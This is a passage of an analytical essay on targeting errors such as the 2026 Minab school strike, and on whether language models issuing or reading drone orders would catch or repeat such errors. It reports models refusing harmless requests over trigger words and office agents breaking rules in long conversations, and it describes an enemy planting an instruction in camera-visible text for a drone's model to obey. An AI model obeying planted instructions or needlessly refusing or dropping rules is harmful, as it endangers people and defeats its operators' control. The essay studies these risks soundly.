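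In the last strike in the table, staff at Bagram airfield also had a chance to catch the error. They had access to the no-strike list, and the crew had just sent them the hospital's coordinates, but nobody compared the two. The gunship fired for about half an hour, and the charity's staff phoned Bagram about 12 minutes after the firing began. Crootof gives a death toll of at least 42.

A vision-language model required to return the best match for a walled compound near that field could easily have chosen the hospital too. Asking for more description would help only if the question were specific. "What does the headquarters look like?" would likely get an answer that fits both compounds. It would be better to ask what the headquarters has that other large compounds nearby lack, but the person answering would need to see a picture of both.

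Software could also have compared the coordinates that the crew sent to Bagram with those that the ground troops had requested. The two were about 400 metres apart, and a program could have flagged that gap almost instantly without understanding the description.

### Kabul, where almost anything fitted

By 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bombing at Kabul airport, US forces had many reports of another planned attack. Several mentioned a white Toyota Corolla, according to General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded US forces in the region. When a white Corolla stopped at a compound that analysts associated with Islamic State, a drone began to follow it. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid group. About eight hours later, a missile killed him and nine others, seven of them children.

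White Corollas are very common in Kabul, and most of what the analysts saw was ordinary behaviour that a bomber might also show. Ahmadi and colleagues loaded water containers into the car, and the analysts mistook these for explosives. Such a sighting is weak evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 500 white Corollas and one belongs to a bomber, who is certain to load heavy containers that day. If one ordinary driver in ten does the same, seeing it raises the chance that a given car is the bomber's from 0.2% to about 2%. A second, independent observation of equal strength raises it to about 17%, so the car probably still isn't the bomber's, even though both observations fit the suspicion.

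The compound made this car more suspicious than a random one, but it also meant the analysts had a theory before they had watched the driver do anything. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, reviewed the strike and blamed execution errors, poor communication and confirmation bias, which is the tendency to interpret new information as support for what one already believes. He also found that the video showed a child at the scene two minutes before the launch, though only someone looking for a child would easily have noticed. One of his recommendations was to have someone present whose job is to challenge the identification.

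The drone's camera supplied new information all day, but people used it to confirm the match instead of testing it. No single check failed here the way the database did in Belgrade.

### What is established about Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab during lessons. The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guards naval base. According to Just Security, the building had once belonged to the base, but a fence put up between 2013 and 2016 separated the two, and the school had painted walls, a sports field and its own public entrances. Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) includes a satellite image from 1 December 2025 that shows the separate school with people in front of it.

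The evidence that the missiles were American is very strong. Video shows a Tomahawk hitting the base next door on the same day, and the United States is the only country in the war known to use Tomahawks. President Trump first blamed Iran, but by June he was saying "Mistakes are made; war is nasty", according to Reader Supported News' *Pentagon*. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* reports that the United States had still not accepted responsibility five months after the strike.

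Reported death tolls vary. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 dead in March, citing Iranian state media, and Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) gave about 180 in May. The local prosecutor's final count is 156, including 120 pupils and an unborn child, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). A United Nations mission counted 157. The lower totals come from later counts and are probably more accurate.

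### The old label and the 2019 note

The explanation for the strike comes mostly from anonymous officials. In March, the New York Times reported the military inquiry's preliminary finding that officers at Central Command had created the coordinates from Defense Intelligence Agency data that still labelled the school as part of the base. If that is right, the missiles went where the officers intended, but the officers were wrong about what was there. A drone-maker in Ukraine, judging from the outside, likewise told Military Times that it was almost certainly a strike on the given coordinates.

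Accounts of the label differ. One person told the Washington Post that the target list identified the building as a factory, while another knew of an arms depot in the same area and wasn't sure whether US forces had confused the building with the depot. Either account could be compatible with a general label for the base, but it would take an official report to establish which entry the planners used.

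The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst had flagged the change years earlier, in 2019, using a digital tool with no link to the official target database. People reviewed the building several times after that without updating its database entry. The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule.

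In July, US senator Kaine (2026) wrote to the Pentagon to ask why the school "continued to be revalidated" after the analyst's warning. This may be partly because revalidating an entry can mean confirming that it is still in the database and has a valid label, without anyone looking at the building again.

Two further checks might have caught the error. Albergotti (2026) explains in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that reviewers would normally look over each target in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and could ask for a computer comparison of old and new satellite images if they noticed something odd. But reviewers with only the old information had little reason to find anything odd. The second check, target vetting, is an optional process that examines the intelligence behind a target. According to The Decoder, it remains unclear whether anyone started it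 for the Iranian targets. In July, two of CNN's sources said that senior commanders had ignored warnings about the targets out of "expediency", according to Consortium News' *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (2026).

These accounts are consistent with each other, but they come from people whose own organisations may be at fault. Intelligence officials have a reason to stress that commanders ignored warnings, and commanders to stress that the data was wrong.

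### The dispute over AI

The United States used Maven heavily in the Iran campaign. Maven is a targeting system that the Pentagon began in 2017 and the software company Palantir now runs. It combines satellite and drone images, radar and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. Maven also helped choose which unit should strike a target and with what munitions, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Anthropic's language model Claude was part of the system.

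Published descriptions of Claude's role differ. Albergotti writes that it scanned and summarised documents, while The Decoder writes that it suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) gives the same number for targets US forces hit in the first 24 hours. Neither figure shows whether a model proposed the school.

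In Albergotti's Semafor article of 18 March, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign blamed the people who had built the target lists. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because it can take in far more information and even an internet search could have turned up the school. A week earlier, officials had also told the New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause.

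Six months later, Bloomberg published an investigation that cited officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. Erfan's article in a partisan newsletter, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), lists the causes Bloomberg reported: flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and an overreliance on AI. The article's headline mentions only AI, one of the four causes. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

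The two accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. People could have left the wrong label in the database, Maven could have recommended the site because of that label, and other people could have trusted the recommendation without checking it. Where the accounts do conflict, Bloomberg's is probably more reliable, because its sources had worked on the review, whereas much of the March article describes how targeting normally works and what reviewers "would have" done. But outsiders can't read the document Bloomberg's sources described, and "overreliance on AI" might mean anything from accepting a list of recommendations unread to using Maven to sort images.

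| Claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The building was a school, separate from the base | Satellite images over several years | Established |
| A US missile hit it | Video, fragments and the preliminary inquiry | Very likely, without formal acceptance by the US |
| The coordinates came from old target data | Officials speaking to several news outlets | Likely |
| An analyst flagged the change in 2019 | Los Angeles Times report, which a senator's letter echoes | Likely |
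| Senior commanders ignored warnings about the targets | CNN's sources | Reported |
| Maven recommended the site | Bloomberg's investigation | Reported, with its effect on the decision unclear |
| A language model misread an order | None | Unsupported |

The Pentagon's position has changed little. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said the investigation was "coming to an end". According to Crust News, CNN reported in July that nobody had ordered the standard intelligence review of what went wrong. Bloomberg reported on 15 October that the report had been almost finished for months but would not be published until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest. On 20 October, Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, said the investigation was continuing and the results would come out in due course, according to *Хегсет* (2026), from Russia's state news agency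 RIA Novosti (РИА Новости). That appears to be the latest official statement, and there was no sign of the report by early December.

### Checks that use the same record

In Belgrade and apparently in Minab, people aimed accurately at a place they had wrongly identified, and reviewers then checked the target against data with the same gap. The order to destroy an arms agency or a naval base was clear enough, so reading it more carefully would not have revealed that the target was an embassy or a school.

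Adding reviewers does little to catch location errors if they all rely on the same outdated information. Suppose three reviewers each catch 90% of wrong targets. If they work from independent information, only one wrong target in 1,000 gets past all three. If they read the same labels, all three may approve every target whose label is wrong. Just Security points out that a military lawyer who relied on the old classification would also have missed the error.

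The other three strikes fit this pattern only loosely. The Kunduz no-strike list was correct, but nobody used it. Near Kandahar, the wrong coordinates came from an instrument, and in Kabul, people kept receiving new information from the camera but misinterpreted it. In all five cases, nobody with the power to stop the strike effectively checked the target against evidence that could have shown it was wrong. Such evidence existed each time, and in Belgrade and Minab an intelligence officer had already raised a doubt.

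### What a language model could catch, repeat or speed up

| Strike | What software could catch | How a language model could repeat the error |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | A newer directory or map with the embassy's address | Estimating a position from nearby addresses and giving it exact coordinates |
| Near Kandahar | A target at the requester's own position (ordinary code is enough) | Accepting "the marked position" without showing where it is |
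| Kunduz | Coordinates and a description that lead to different buildings | Choosing the best match for the description and dropping the coordinates |
| Kabul | Innocent explanations for what the camera shows | Treating each new sighting as support for the saved target |
| Minab | Maps, business listings and recent images that show a school | Summarising the old label in fluent, confident prose |

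A language model might have helped most at Minab. The school had been online for years, and Albergotti notes that it appeared even in Iranian business listings. Some targeting experts want software to check every target against public services such as Google Maps and pass any mismatch to a person, according to The Decoder. A language model would suit this work because it can read listings in Persian and recognise that several spellings refer to one school. It would raise false alarms, since public maps contain mistakes and an enemy could list a barracks as a clinic. But a false alarm would only mean checking the target again, and there is time for that when the target is a building on a fixed base.

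The model needs access to the right sources, though. If it can search only the official target database, it will find the old label and nothing to contradict it. Connecting the tool that held the 2019 note would have helped more than a better model. Even then, a summary could omit the note, as summaries omitted rules in the tests of office agents. Just Security warns that a system like Maven may have "laundered" the old classification by giving it an air of analytical confidence.

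Speed makes these errors more numerous even if each target is no more likely to be wrong. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. *Why won’t the Pentagon say if it’s using AI* quotes Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, giving a total of 13,000 targets in 38 days. If one database entry in 1,000 wrongly listed a civilian building as military, that campaign would include about 13 such buildings. (The rate is invented, and no public figure exists for the real one.)

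Spending an hour rechecking each of the first day's targets would have taken 1,000 working hours, or an eight-hour shift for 125 people, which is a lot on the eve of a war. But Albergotti reports that Central Command's target list developed over decades, so much of the checking could have happened years earlier, and software could have repeated it every night.

There is little evidence about whether Maven has made targeting more accurate overall. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) argues that nothing supports its advocates' claim that it has. A rise in deaths after Maven's introduction doesn't show that Maven caused the rise, since the number and kind of strikes also changed. Military Times cites figures from 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time and human analysts 84%. Those figures are old, and they measure recognition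 in images, whereas the planners at Minab seem to have known a building's exact position but been wrong about what it was.

For a drone that takes orders in plain language, this exposes a gap in the readbacks described earlier. A pin on a map shows the operator which building the software chose, but if the pin and its label come from the same old database, the operator will see a naval base exactly where the order leads them to expect one. The readback would need to show where the label came from and how old it is, as in this invented example:

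```
target:            building at the marked position
label:             naval stores
source of label:   target database, entered 2012
latest image:      3 months old, not yet compared with label
other sources:     public map lists a school here
```

A fixed program can fill in the dates and stop if the latest image is missing or nobody has compared it with the label. It should also record where each source got its information, because agreement between two databases adds no evidence if one copied the other.

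## How do these errors differ from misunderstandings between soldiers?

People have also misread orders when no outdated database or dead battery was to blame. On 25 October 1854, during the Battle of Balaklava in Crimea, the British commander, Lord Raglan, sent his cavalry a short written order to stop the Russians from taking away some guns. The cavalry charged a different set of guns. The National Army Museum's *In Their Own Words* reports that 260 of the Light Brigade's 673 men were killed, wounded or captured.

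### Which guns?

Hansard, the record of debates in the British Parliament, includes the order in a letter from Lord Lucan, who commanded the cavalry. The order, like the one to watch the white truck, left the reader to infer a lot.

| Phrase | What it left open |
|---|---|
| "advance rapidly to the Front" | Which way was the front? |
| "follow the Enemy" | Which enemy troops? Attack them, or only keep up with them? |
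| "try to prevent the Enemy carrying away the Guns" | Which guns, and at what cost? |
| "Troop of Horse Artillery may accompany" | Should the cavalry wait for it, when the order was also marked "Immediate"? |
| "French cavalry is on your Left" | Would the French join in, or did Lucan have to invite them? |

From high ground about a quarter of a mile behind Lucan, Raglan could see the whole Russian position. He meant British guns that the Russians had captured that morning from Ottoman troops on a ridge called the Causeway Heights. Lucan was lower down and couldn't see those guns. According to the National Army Museum, the cavalry commanders could see only a Russian battery at the end of a heavily defended valley, but Lucan insisted he could see no guns at all.

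Lucan asked for clarification, as a cautious drone should. He asked Captain Louis Nolan, who had brought the order, "where? and to do what?" By Lucan's account, Nolan pointed to the far end of the valley and replied, "There, my Lord, is your Enemy; there are your Guns." Lucan had a strong motive to blame Nolan, who died at the start of the charge and never gave his own version.

Clarifying questions work only if the person answering knows the answer and the person asking feels free to doubt it. Nolan was angry and already thought Lucan too timid. Army regulations also required officers to obey an aide-de-camp such as Nolan as readily as the general he served. A drone's operator could give a wrong answer just as confidently, and KnowNo, like most methods for asking clarifying questions, assumes the answer is correct.

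Raglan and Lucan also disagreed about whether the order stood alone. Raglan had earlier ordered the cavalry to advance and recover the heights, and in a letter printed in Hansard he argued that the new order was linked to that one. That link would put "the guns" on the heights. According to Hansard's *Report of the Battle of Balaklava*, Lucan told the House of Lords that it was a fresh order, unconnected to the earlier one. Fragmentary orders cause the same problem for language models.

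They even argued over a full stop. Lucan's original of the earlier order had one after "ordered", followed by "Advance on two fronts", which he read as an instruction to the cavalry. In Raglan's copy, the infantry "has been ordered to advance on Two Fronts". (Lucan accepted that the mistake might have come from a copy he had supplied himself.)

Lucan also claimed that Raglan was wrong to think the Russians were removing any guns. If so, part of the order referred to something that wasn't happening, and reading the order more carefully would not have revealed that.

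### What armies do about it

Freestone (2026), in *AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command*, lists several ways in which armies reduce misunderstandings, including phonetic alphabets, compulsory readback and standard formats for orders. One format, SMEAC, has headings for situation, mission, execution, administration and logistics, and command and signal. Even a much shorter form would have helped at Balaklava:

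```
who:      cavalry
task:     stop the enemy removing captured guns
which:    British guns in the redoubts taken this morning
where:    Causeway Heights
purpose:  recover the heights
```

Anyone filling in this form has to name the guns. Raglan's staff may not have felt the need to name them, because Nolan had already heard the instructions. Lucan said that General Airey, who signed the order, told him he had explained it to Nolan aloud and written it down only as Nolan was turning his horse to leave.

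A word-for-word readback would have helped little, since Lucan could have repeated "the guns" perfectly. A back brief, in which the recipient explains what he is about to do, would have exposed the mistake as soon as Raglan heard "battery at the end of the valley". A back brief would take seconds by radio, but in 1854 it would have taken a rider several minutes, and the order was marked immediate.

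Commander's intent covers cases when the order no longer fits events. If Lucan had known that the purpose was to recover the heights, he could have seen that a charge along the valley floor would not achieve it. The US Army formally adopted the idea in 1982, borrowing from an older German practice that depended heavily on trust and on commanders knowing their subordinates personally.

Shared training lets commanders leave things out of their orders. They don't have to add "and try not to lose your men", because everyone in the unit already knows it. Freestone cites this kind of unspoken intent as something a machine can't extract from the words of a command alone. A developer can write the rule about casualties into a prompt, but listing everything else that a unit takes for granted is much harder.

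### How often trained people get it wrong

The best human figures on readback come from air traffic control. In studies of American controllers and pilots in the 1990s, Kim Cardosi found mistakes in no more than 1% of pilots' readbacks. Controllers failed to correct about 40% of those mistakes, so at most about four readbacks in 1,000 contained an uncorrected mistake.

This rate is very low, but it only measures how accurately pilots repeat instructions. A pilot can repeat an altitude correctly and then set the wrong one. Pilots and controllers also use a small vocabulary of numbers, runways and callsigns, with nothing as open to interpretation as "the white truck". Field and laboratory studies from the same decade, summarised in a report for the FAA (the US aviation regulator), found that readback errors increased as controllers' messages became more complex. Pilots don't always repeat the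 whole message. At American approach-control centres, Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix found that full readbacks rose from 60% in 1996 to over 82% in 2004.

The 40% figure is more useful for drones because it measures how often a trained listener misses an error in a readback. In the hypothetical five-stage system, about 8% of orders had been misread by the time they reached the operator. An operator who missed errors as often as those controllers did would let through misreadings in about 3% of all orders. A drone's operator may do worse, since the controllers were comparing two short strings of words, while the operator may have to tell one white truck from another in a picture.

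Language models could help listen for errors. In an example from *SCOPE* (2026), a controller told a pilot to turn to heading 330, and the pilot read back "30" and added a digit to the callsign. A simpler checking program passed this readback as correct, but a language model flagged it. *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (2026) uses worked examples to teach a model which errors matter, so that it treats an altitude wrong by 1,000 feet as critical and ignores an "ehm".

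People do much worse when they have to apply an order to unforeseen events. Shattuck and Woods (2000), in *Communication Of Intent In Military Command and Control Systems*, tested this with four US Army battalions. Each battalion commander wrote an order with a statement of intent, and four company commanders wrote their own orders from it and briefed them back. Everyone then faced two surprises. In one, the enemy blocked a company from completing its task. In the other, the company succeeded early and had to decide what to do next.

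The battalion commanders first described what they would expect each company commander to do, then watched videos of the company commanders thinking aloud.

| Result | Decisions, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| The battalion commander judged that the decision matched his intent | 17 (53%) |
| Of those, it matched only by luck, because the company commander had misread the situation | 3 |
| Of those, it was really quite different, but "along the right lines" | 3 |
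| Genuine matches | 11 (34%) |

The company commanders who succeeded checked where everyone was, referred to the statement of intent and planned to coordinate with neighbouring units. Most of those who failed didn't mention the intent. Some stuck rigidly to the plan, and a few refused to decide without more information. The company commanders had served under their battalion commanders for between a week and 21 months, and how long they had served together made no clear difference.

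The 34% rate comes from only 32 decisions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 52%. That range should be wider because the same few people made several decisions each. Shattuck and Woods also designed the surprises so that following the plan wouldn't be enough. The 34% therefore doesn't measure how often soldiers misunderstand ordinary orders, and it isn't a suitable pass mark for a model that only has to find a bridge.

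It does suggest that a written statement of intent is a weaker safeguard than doctrine implies. The Pentagon's Orchestrator challenge calls for software that turns a commander's intent into action, which these trained officers managed only about a third of the time when the plan broke down. The three lucky matches are also a warning for anyone testing a drone, because a test that counted only correct actions would have credited those officers with an understanding they didn't have.

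### Would a soldier simply ask?

*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (Madge, Purver and Poesio, 2025) suggests that people may be more likely than language models to guess which object an instruction means instead of asking. A soldier ordered to watch "the white truck" when there are three might guess, where a model would ask. The study used 100 text conversations between pairs of people playing Minecraft, a game in which players build with coloured blocks. One player, the architect, could see the finished design but couldn't touch anything. The other, the builder, had to build it from the architect's instructions.

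The builders made 182 requests for clarification, and 77% of the conversations contained at least one. Most of the requests were about missing details, such as "what color blocks?" Builders almost never asked about phrases that could refer to more than one thing. In 16 cases, a phrase such as "the red end" could have meant either of two things in the game, and the builder never asked which one was meant.

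Madge and colleagues then gave language models the same conversations, cut off at the same points. Llama 3.3 70B asked a relevant question in 5 of the 16 cases, and a small DeepSeek model did so in 3. An older Llama model did so in none, or in up to 3 when prompted to reason step by step.

In one conversation, the architect referred to "the previous one". The human builder guessed wrong and had to redo the work. A model given the same message generated a question about which of two possible meanings was right.

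The comparison favours the models in one respect, because their instructions required them to ask a question if anything was unclear. The numbers are also small, and only one person judged whether the questions were relevant. All the models are well behind today's best.

The builders also often had good reason to stay silent. Many ambiguous phrases were harmless, as when an architect said "that's perfect" without specifying what was perfect, and a misplaced block is easy to move. Builders often placed the blocks first and then asked "like that?", a habit the models didn't share. Acting first and checking afterward is an efficient way to build a tower. It would also work for a surveillance drone, which could fly to a truck and send a picture of it, but not for a missile, because a strike can't be undone.

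People were more careful when Testoni and colleagues asked them about one of several buses, but there was no earlier conversation, and describing two buses took little effort. The person standing in for the Army Research Laboratory's robot also asked for clarification often, but the experimenters' rules required it. People seem to ask when missing information stops them from acting or when someone has trained them to. Otherwise, they often choose the interpretation that seems most natural.

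If soldiers behave like the builders, they would probably ask how long to watch the truck more readily than which truck to watch, but nobody has shown that soldiers behave this way. Soldiers have more to lose than Minecraft players, and their training encourages them to confirm orders, but they may be reluctant to question a superior or use the radio near an enemy.

### Soldiers and models side by side

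In the table, "measured" means an experiment compared people with models. "Argued" means the difference follows from reasoning, or from separate tests of people and models that weren't designed for comparison.

| | Soldiers | Language models | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared background | Training, briefings and local knowledge | Public manuals and whatever is in the prompt | Argued |
| Noticing an absurd result | Often object, though they may still go ahead | May follow an odd order fluently, unless a separate check stops them | Argued |
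| Asking | Rarely asked about ambiguous words | Asked more often, when told to | Measured, in a building game |
| Refusing | Can refuse, and answer for it afterwards | Sometimes refuse harmless requests because of a trigger word | Argued |
| Fatigue and stress | Get tired and frightened | Don't tire, but break more rules after long conversations | Argued |
| Repeatability | Nobody can replay a decision exactly | Can give identical outputs, with the right software | Argued |
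| Speed | Often seconds or minutes | From milliseconds to about 20 seconds | Argued |
| Many units making one mistake | Partly independent judgements | Copies tend to fail together | Argued |

Soldiers can notice that something is wrong and still make the error. Lucan thought the charge useless and dangerous, and Lord Cardigan, who led the Light Brigade, also objected, but both went ahead. At Kunduz, the crew realised that an empty field couldn't be the target, then chose the hospital instead. Still, a person's doubt gives others a chance to intervene, while a model may show no sign of doubt.

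Exhaustion can make a soldier misread an order. Models don't tire, but the office agents broke more rules after long conversations and in urgent tasks. A platoon can often tell that its radio operator is exhausted, but a model's text stays just as fluent when it has stopped following a rule. The software therefore needs to restate the rules on a schedule instead of waiting for signs of trouble.

The last row probably matters most. Suppose 100 soldiers receive the same order, and each has an independent 2% chance of misreading it. On average two will misread it, and the chance that ten or more do is about 1 in 29,000. Now suppose 100 drones run identical copies of a model that misreads 2% of such orders, and all have the same order, context and settings. There is a 2% chance that all 100 misread the order, and otherwise none do.

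The average number of errors is the same, two per order, but sending 100 drones to the wrong bridge at once could lose a battle, whereas sending two there would be a nuisance. Interpreting the order once and sending the result to every drone also means that one error can misdirect them all, although it keeps the swarm together and gives the operator a single interpretation to check.

Soldiers don't all interpret orders independently either. Lucan misread one order, and hundreds of men acted on his mistake. But Cardigan could object before the charge, whereas identical copies of a model are unlikely to catch each other's mistakes. Checking the first model's output with a different model would help, provided the two don't share weaknesses. However, developers who find a shared error can correct it in every drone with one update, which no army can do with its soldiers.

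### The case against plain language

Freestone's paper, which the Australian Army Research Centre published as its author's own view, argues that armies shouldn't use ordinary language to command machines when much is at stake. According to the paper, ordinary language evolved for dealing with rivals as well as friends, so it leaves room for vagueness and deception, and listeners rely on context to work out what a speaker means. By contrast, engineers design programming languages for a machine that cooperates completely, and a programmer has to spell everything out.

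| | Ambiguity | Context that the receiver has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary language | Always present | A lot |
| Military communications | Reduced by training and set formats | Some |
| Programming languages | Minimal | None |

Freestone argues that armies have spent centuries moving ordinary language towards the bottom row, and that commanding machines in plain sentences moves it back up. Freestone also points to programmers' failed attempts since the 1960s to make computers accept instructions in everyday English, and concludes that "the models will improve, the medium (NL) will not", where NL stands for natural language.

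A second difference is that an enemy may be able to hide an instruction in the information a language model receives, because the model receives its orders and information as one stream of text. A soldier who picks up a leaflet that says "Return to base" knows that it isn't an order, but a drone whose model reads text in its camera image might treat the same words as one. Armies already face false orders on the radio, but Freestone expects people to be harder to fool than current models. The paper presents this as a prediction, since little research compares the two directly.

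The third strand is accountability. Soldiers trust each other's messages partly because a soldier who lies or is careless can lose face or be court-martialed. An army can't punish a model, so Freestone would keep models out of the chain of command and hold their human operators responsible.

The resulting recommendations would limit the Australian Army's use of language models to low-stakes office work such as summarising and translating, and would not let agents issue orders or communicate with each other. A person would have to approve any output that could lead to action outside the computer. Back briefs would be a minimum safeguard, and models would have to be more reliable than human communication.

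One alternative is a battle management language, a standardised language for orders that people and computers should both interpret in exactly one way. It would be especially useful in a coalition, where "contact" and "hold fire" can mean different things to different armies. As with temporal logic, the commander would have to specify how long a contact report lifts the river ban.

Freestone acknowledges that no existing battle management language works well both between people and between people and machines. Someone also has to translate the commander's thoughts into the language, perhaps under fire. And a precise order can still be wrong. A battle management language would have transmitted the Kandahar controller's mistaken coordinates as accurately as correct ones.

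### The case for it, and how both sides hold up

Plain-language control is attractive mainly because it could let one person direct many drones. It also matches how commanders already work, which is by giving orders in sentences. At present, an operator uses a joystick or menus to turn those sentences into settings and waypoints, and the operator can also misunderstand the commander or press the wrong button. Letting the commander speak to the software directly would remove one handover.

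This is plausible but unproven. The published evidence for the workload claim is mainly companies' demonstrations, which don't show how much time operators spend checking, correcting and answering questions. A commander who has to confirm the targets of 20 drones may be busier than an operator flying one. Copying how commanders work also copies the weaknesses in how they work, and Shattuck and Woods found many of these even among officers who shared a profession, a doctrine and a headquarters.

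Current models weaken part of Freestone's case. Early attempts at programming in English failed largely because computers couldn't use context or ask what the user meant. Language models can do both, though unevenly, and in the Minecraft conversations they asked about some ambiguities that people had not questioned. The best models also solve logic puzzles full of "not" and "if" without a mistake. Freestone's description of agents as far too unreliable for ordinary consumers is already out of date.

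A better model still can't tell from the words alone which of three white trucks a speaker meant. It could notice all three and ask which one, but even recent models often leave out some of the candidates.

In its work on how robots might understand intent, the Army Research Laboratory (2017) warned that a person and a robot cannot communicate if they have conflicting pictures of the world. Raglan and Lucan had this problem at Balaklava, where Raglan looked down on one set of guns and Lucan could see either a different set or none. A formal language would have helped by forcing Raglan to specify which guns he meant, and so would a shared picture of the battlefield with the guns circled.

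The two sides also disagree less than they seem to, because most of the systems under development show a person a structured task before acting on an order. Freestone correctly objects that intent can get lost between the order and the task. The disagreement is therefore largely about how many of these losses an operator would catch, and the controllers in the 1990s missed two in five.

That miss rate may be tolerable for simple surveillance, where mistakes are often easy to reverse. So Freestone's ban on all operational use seems too strict there, but about right for orders to attack. Surveillance can also have high stakes, because what people think they see in the video can lead to a strike, as it did in Kabul.
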